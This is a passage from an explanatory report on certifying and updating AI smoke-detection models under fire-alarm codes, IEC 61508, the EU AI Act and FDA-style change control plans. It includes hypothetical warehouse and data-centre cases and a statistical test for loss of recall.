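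If the weights are part of the certified software, a retrained model is a new version, and the old certificate doesn't automatically cover it. The manufacturer would also struggle to describe the change under the procedure above. The list of affected files might contain only the weights file, but the list of affected functions would have to include all fire detection. A certifier could reasonably respond by repeating every detection test, which is feasible for an annual update but impractical for the monthly retraining that Fuego's team did.

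FIA's and NSI's 2025 guidance on BS 5839-1 doesn't mention trained models, although FIA's guide covers firmware updates and remote access, and NSI's bulletin lists a new clause on remote services. The closest thing to an exemption for routine updates is the American code committee's draft definition of "cybersecurity-related only" software, whose presence "in no way affects" how the panel's other software runs (NFPA, 2022). A retrained model could hardly qualify, since retraining is meant to change what sets off the alarm.

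### Impact analysis in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is stricter than either building code about the order of steps. Before anyone changes the software, engineers carry out an *impact analysis*, which identifies the functions and modules the change could affect and any hazards it could create. An authorised person uses that analysis to decide whether the work may start. The team then returns to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and repeats the checks from there. The team also records the request, the analysis, the decision and the test results.

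How much the team has to retest depends on how much risk the system is meant to remove. At the lowest level of risk reduction, checking the changed module may be enough. At higher levels, the standard recommends checking every module that the change could affect, and then the complete system.

The building codes contain most of the same elements as IEC 61508, but they rely on testing a fixed sample instead of on an analysis. Testing a sample can reveal a fault that an analysis left out, but a sample of 18 devices can miss a small fault that a good engineer would have predicted.

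In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report on using AI in safety functions, TR 5469. It sorts AI components into three classes: those for which existing safety standards are sufficient, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known set of methods is enough. A small network with a narrow task might fall into the second class. The report is guidance, so a manufacturer can't be certified against it.

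### A loading bay full of dust

A hypothetical warehouse in London has 120 automatic detectors, 12 of them cameras that run the same smoke-detection model. It had seven false alarms in a year, or 5.8 per 100 detectors, so the British code recommends an in-depth investigation. Six came from the camera in the loading bay, where sweeping and reversing lorries stir up dust. The model scored the dust between 0.52 and 0.66, above the alarm threshold of 0.50. The site manager asks the maintenance company to raise the threshold to 0.70.

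That would have prevented all six alarms, but neither the manager nor the technician with the password should be able to order it alone. The technician first checks whether the product's certificate covers a setting of 0.70. If it doesn't, nobody has tested the camera at the setting the warehouse would use. If the change also departs from the code's recommendations, it is a variation, which NSI's *PUBLICATION OF BS 5839-1:2025* says may be acceptable "subject to the agreement of all interested parties". Green's list of people to consult before designing a system is a sensible guide to who these parties are: the user, the designer and other consultants, the fire-safety authority and the insurer.

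Suppose the technician next runs a smoke test, releasing test smoke ten times in different parts of the bay. At 0.50 the camera detects every release, after 40 seconds on average. At 0.70 it misses two releases behind a parked lorry and takes 95 seconds to detect the others. Ten releases are too few to estimate recall, but two misses where a lorry fire would start are a good reason to refuse the request as it stands.

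The parties could instead agree to raise the threshold only between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m., when staff load the lorries. All the dust alarms happened during those hours, and someone is always in the bay then to notice a fire.

| Log-book item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reason | Six dust alarms in 12 months, scores 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Change | Loading-bay camera only: threshold 0.70 from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., 0.50 otherwise |
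| Known loss | Two of ten smoke releases missed at 0.70, both behind a lorry |
| Compensation | Heat detector above the bay; a trained person present during loading |
| Agreed by | Site manager, designer, maintenance company, insurer, fire-safety authority |
| Expiry | After 60 days, or earlier if the model or the layout of the bay changes |
| Permanent correction | Vacuum cleaner instead of brooms; trial of a multi-sensor detector |

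The person in the bay needs clear instructions, because loading takes place during the hours when London's crews don't attend an automatic alarm. Someone who sees smoke has to operate a call point and also ring the fire brigade. The panel's clock also needs checking, because if it is an hour slow, the higher threshold will last until 3 p.m., after everyone has left. NSI's bulletin makes the same point about systems with time-related filters.

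Under NFPA 72, the contractor would test everything the loading-bay camera sets off, plus 12 of the other detectors and call points. Testing those 12 would show that the new programming hadn't disabled anything else, but the technician needs the ten releases to check whether the camera still recognises smoke in the bay.

The summaries of the British code give no time limit for a variation, so the parties have to set one. The threshold should return to 0.50 automatically on the expiry date. A detector that someone has switched off appears on the panel as disabled, but one with a threshold of 0.70, or even 0.99, looks normal. A forgotten adjustment could stay in place for years and be discovered only after a fire.

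### When nobody can list what changed

Suppose the manufacturer instead offers a new version of the model, retrained on dust. The threshold change affected one camera for six hours a day, and it could only make that camera less sensitive. Nobody can say exactly which fires it would miss, but they would have to be in that camera's view during those hours. The new model runs on all 12 cameras day and night, and it may score any scene higher or lower than before.

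All of these rules depend on separating what a change affects from what it doesn't. Retraining a network affects detection on every camera, so there are no "unaffected" cameras to sample. Treating the model as executive software would be worse, because the technician would test 10% of the system, find that the cameras send signals and the sounders work, and learn almost nothing about what the model now classifies as smoke.

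The rules still work for everything around the model. The wiring, the panel's programming and the link to the monitoring station haven't changed, and testing a sample is a reasonable way to confirm that. But changing the model could affect everything it detects, which under IEC 61508 points towards testing the complete detection function again. The manufacturer would have to do most of this testing, using a recurrence test set and a large collection of real fires not used in training. It could then give each site the number of negative flips along with the new version.

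The site would still have to test each camera, since the manufacturer has never seen this warehouse. Three smoke releases at each of 12 cameras, at ten minutes each, would take six hours. That is tolerable once or twice a year, but monthly model updates would require 72 hours of testing a year. The manufacturer would therefore do better to group its corrections into occasional updates, though the site would then wait some months longer for a fix to the false alarms caused by dust. A temporary threshold with an expiry date would work well in the meantime.

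## Law on correcting a safety model after release: the EU AI Act and pre-approved change plans

The building codes have no clear rule for a retrained model. The European Union's AI Act has one, but the Act covers only some fire detectors. Its heaviest duties apply to AI systems it classifies as *high-risk*. The Act divides those duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

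### Which fire detectors the Act covers

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives "fire alarm controlling systems in cloud computing centres" as an example. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, none of the Act's exceptions apply to such a system, because it helps prevent damage to the centre and harm to people. The page relies on draft guidelines, which aren't binding.

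An ordinary office isn't on that list, but a detector can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws. This applies if the AI is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices, but not the law on construction products, which covers most smoke detectors in buildings. An ordinary office detector is therefore probably not high-risk.

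Annex I includes radio equipment, but a wireless detector isn't high-risk on that basis if it needs an outside assessment only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this rule to the Act in July 2026 as Article 6(1c). It is less clear whether a flame detector for a refinery is high-risk, since Annex I also includes equipment for explosive atmospheres.

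Forests aren't on Annex III's list of infrastructure either, so a fire agency's wildfire camera is probably not high-risk if it only alerts an operator. But point 5(d) of the annex covers AI systems that dispatch firefighters or decide which emergency gets a crew first. Software that automatically sent fire engines to a smoke plume would probably fall under it.

Power companies' cameras are harder to classify. The Commission's page lists camera systems that protect the perimeter of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but not patrol robots in heating plants, because the robots can only detect problems, not intervene. The page also lists a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, because a missed warning could endanger people. A missed fire could too, so the robot and bridge examples are difficult to reconcile. The Omnibus seems closer to the reasoning in the bridge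 example, since under its new Article 6(1b) an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, including data-centre fire alarms, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which are outside the postponed sections, presumably have no effect on fire detectors until those dates.

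### One missed fire in a data centre

Suppose that in March 2028 a battery cabinet starts to smoke in a cloud data centre. The camera's model scores the smoke at 0.31, below the 0.50 threshold, and raises no alarm. A technician smells the smoke 12 minutes later, but the fire destroys the room. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out what the two companies must then do.

They first need the logs, the system's automatic records. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help to identify risks. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for the provider. Six months is far longer than the 24 hours of video in China's draft standard for water cannons. But the Act doesn't list the events that a fire detector should record. A log of alarms alone would contain nothing about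 this fire, so the provider should also record scores below the threshold.

The deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the deployer has reason to think that the detector presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also stop using the detector for the time being. Switching off a fire detector can increase the danger, because a camera that misses battery smoke may still detect a burning cable. The deployer therefore needs other detectors or a person on patrol before it switches the camera off.

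Whether the provider must file a formal report depends on the harm. *Article 3* defines a *serious incident* as one in which the AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain kinds of serious harm. "Indirectly" presumably covers harm from the 12-minute delay, even though the model didn't start the fire. *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

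| Result of the missed fire | Latest date for the report |
| --- | --- |
| Small fire, little damage | No report under Article 73 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that the system probably contributed, and it can send an incomplete report first. A false alarm can also be a serious incident, for instance if it triggers sprinklers that soak a hall full of servers. But a missed fire that a technician puts out with an extinguisher needs no report, even though it may reveal the same fault as a missed fire that destroys a room.

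After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. An engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.30 that night may protect the other rooms but make it harder to reconstruct what happened. The provider should save the weights, thresholds and logs, tell the authorities, and then make the change, all of which can happen within hours. The authorities have seven days to take their own measures, which can include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

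Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements include an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions under Article 15. One missed fire doesn't prove that a detector fails this requirement, because a detector with a declared recall of 90% will miss about one fire in ten even when it works as declared. But if the investigation shows that it misses most battery fires, the provider would struggle to justify calling its accuracy appropriate for a room full of batteries, even if its overall recall is 90%.

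The provider also has to collect and review experience from all the sites that use its system. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template should provide for each site to report every fire, however it was discovered. If the provider collects only verdicts on alarms, it will, like the wildfire networks, not learn about fires that raised no alarm.

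### Systems that learn from their own alarms

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists these loops as one reason a model's input data can drift from its training data.

The blind spot for missed fires could create such a loop. A model trained only on its own alarms would get better at ignoring dust but would never learn from the battery smoke it missed. Fuego's threshold rule creates another kind of loop, because the scores from one fire can make the system miss the next one.

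The rule may not apply to a model that engineers retrain a few times a year. *Recital 128* describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which suggests a system that changes without an engineer. But the training data can have the same gap in either case, so a provider should look for missed fires before any retraining.

### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

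Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that was not planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

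| Change to the data-centre detector | New assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| Larger text on the operator's screen | No |
| Unplanned retraining, after which the declared recall still holds | Unclear |
| Unplanned retraining that lowers recall below the declared level | Yes |
| Retraining within limits set in the first assessment | No |
| A new software architecture | Probably |
| Automatic release of extinguishing gas, if the first assessment covered only alarms | Yes |

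The second row is unclear because the article's definition covers only changes that *do* affect compliance, while Recital 128 refers to changes that *may* affect it. Retraining can change the score of any image, so almost every unplanned retraining would need a new assessment under the recital's wording. A provider following the article's wording could first test the new version and then conclude that it needs no new assessment.

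The Act has a clearer exception for planned changes: Article 43 exempts those that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption covers only systems that continue to learn, but Article 3's definition of "substantial modification" excludes planned changes to any system, so planned retraining by engineers should qualify too. The documentation must describe the changes in detail and explain how the system will remain compliant. A plan to retrain the model "when necessary" would surely be too vague, but the Act doesn't limit how much recall an update may lose.

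Article 43 also makes a new assessment easier for critical infrastructure by letting the provider do it without an outside body, although the Commission can change this later. The AI Act would require the provider only to repeat its own checks and update its documents, but a certifier may still have to approve the detector under product standards.

The data centre's operator may want to retrain the model on its own dust alarms. If that amounts to a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the operator the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, access for testing and information about known limitations and "failure modes". That information should include any kind of smoke that the model is known to miss.

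### An incentive to leave an old detector alone

If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a detector model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption ends when the provider makes a "significant change" to the design, which Recital 177 treats as essentially the same as a substantial modification.

This gives providers a reason not to correct a known error. If a company retrains a detector that misses battery smoke, it may have to bring the whole system into line with the Act, while a competitor that leaves the same error in a similar detector remains exempt. The company that retrains probably can't use the exception for planned changes either, because that exception covers changes planned at the first assessment, and an exempt detector has never had one.

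Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A system for a private data centre has no such deadline, so customers may have to demand the correction themselves.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a procedure for planned changes to AI models. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application each time. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* dates the first final guidance to December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends that a plan contain three parts:

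- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

A hypothetical program detects collapsed lungs on X-rays but performs poorly with a new brand of X-ray machine. The planned change is to retrain it on images from that machine. The test protocol fixes the test images and the share of collapsed lungs that the new version must find. The impact assessment covers whether retraining could worsen results on the old machines. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it. Detecting broken ribs as well would require a new application, because it changes the program's intended use. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application.

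The main advantage of a pre-approved change plan is that the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it knows the result. After months of work on an update, a small loss of recall can easily seem acceptable.

### A change plan for a smoke detector

A plan for the data-centre camera could look like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Planned changes | Up to four retrainings a year on checked false alarms and missed fires; threshold between 0.40 and 0.60 |
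| Not covered | New sensors, a new network architecture, other kinds of building, automatic extinguishing |
| Test data | 1,000 separate smoke events from sites that supplied no training data, plus the recurrence test set |
| Limit on lost recall | With 95% confidence, less than 2 percentage points below the originally assessed version; no battery fire lost |
| Impact assessment | Which kinds of smoke resemble the new "no smoke" examples, and which other detectors cover the room |
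| Release | A few sites first, with the old version still running silently |
| Stop condition | The new version misses a real fire that the old one detects, or two on-site smoke tests that the old one passes |

If the stop condition is met, every site returns to the old version and the plan is suspended until a fresh assessment. One lost fire would be too strict a trigger for a large wildfire network, but a data centre may go decades without a fire, and waiting for a second lost fire could take years.

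To check the recall limit, the team runs the original and new versions on the same n smoke events. Let b be the number that only the original detects, and c the number that only the new one detects. The net loss is (b − c) / n, and its approximate upper limit at 95% confidence is

(b − c) / n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The new version passes if this is below 0.02.

| Events | Only original detects | Only new detects | Net loss | Upper limit | Result |
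| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12 | 9 | 0.3% | 1.1% | Pass |
| 1,000 | 25 | 10 | 1.5% | 2.5% | Fail |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 2.3% | Fail |

In the last row the two versions do equally well, but 100 events are too few to rule out a loss of 2 points.

Each update has to be compared with the original version, because small losses add up. If updates were compared only with the one before, an update that lost 15 detections in 1,000 events and gained 5 would pass, with a net loss of 1 percentage point and an upper limit of 1.7 points. Five such updates could reduce recall from 90% to 85% without any failing.

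### Why the medical model fits fire detection poorly

The FDA's procedure needs enough confirmed cases for a test. For a common disease, a large hospital can collect thousands, and later scans often show what the program missed. Fires are much rarer. If a provider's model monitors 200 data centres and each has a fire once in 25 years, the provider sees eight fires a year and would need 125 years to collect 1,000.

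Almost all the test events would therefore have to be staged, with smoke cartridges, heated cables or burning batteries in a laboratory. A model could stay within the 2-point limit on cartridge smoke and still exceed it on a real battery fire, which may look quite different. Manufacturers could pool their recordings of real fires, and the plan could require a separate result for these.

The scarcity of fires also weakens monitoring after release. With eight fires a year, a loss of 5 percentage points in recall would cause, on average, one extra missed fire every two and a half years. The provider might release ten more updates before anyone noticed the loss.

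The FDA also reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a data-centre fire alarm could write its own plan, set its own recall limit and confirm that it had met that limit. A deployer could partly make up for the lack of outside review by asking to see the plan before buying, or by having its insurer or an independent laboratory review it.

### Fast updates or fresh approval

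The case for fast updates is strongest when the known error is a missed fire. Suppose the battery fault causes two missed fires a year across all sites. If a new outside approval takes six months and an update under a pre-approved plan takes one, waiting for the approval leads to about 0.8 more missed fires on average. Suppose also that the update has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cause one extra missed fire before anyone found it. That adds an average of 0.1 missed fires, so the fast update is better even if outside approval would catch every hidden fault.

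An update that only removes dust alarms has the same risk of a hidden fault, but delaying it doesn't directly cause missed fires. The delay prolongs the false alarms, but a temporary measure, such as the warehouse's threshold with an expiry date, can often reduce them. The case for fresh approval is therefore much stronger here. An outside reviewer also has no customers demanding fewer alarms, and a bad update would weaken detection at every site at once.

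A change plan could treat updates meant to find more fires differently from updates meant to suppress alarms, although the AI Act doesn't make this distinction. The plan could allow a quick release for added smoke examples or a lower threshold, and require outside review for new hard negatives or a higher threshold. A retraining often combines smoke examples with hard negatives, so the provider would have to separate them. In the data centre, the provider could first release a version trained on the battery smoke and hold back the dust examples until the next full review.
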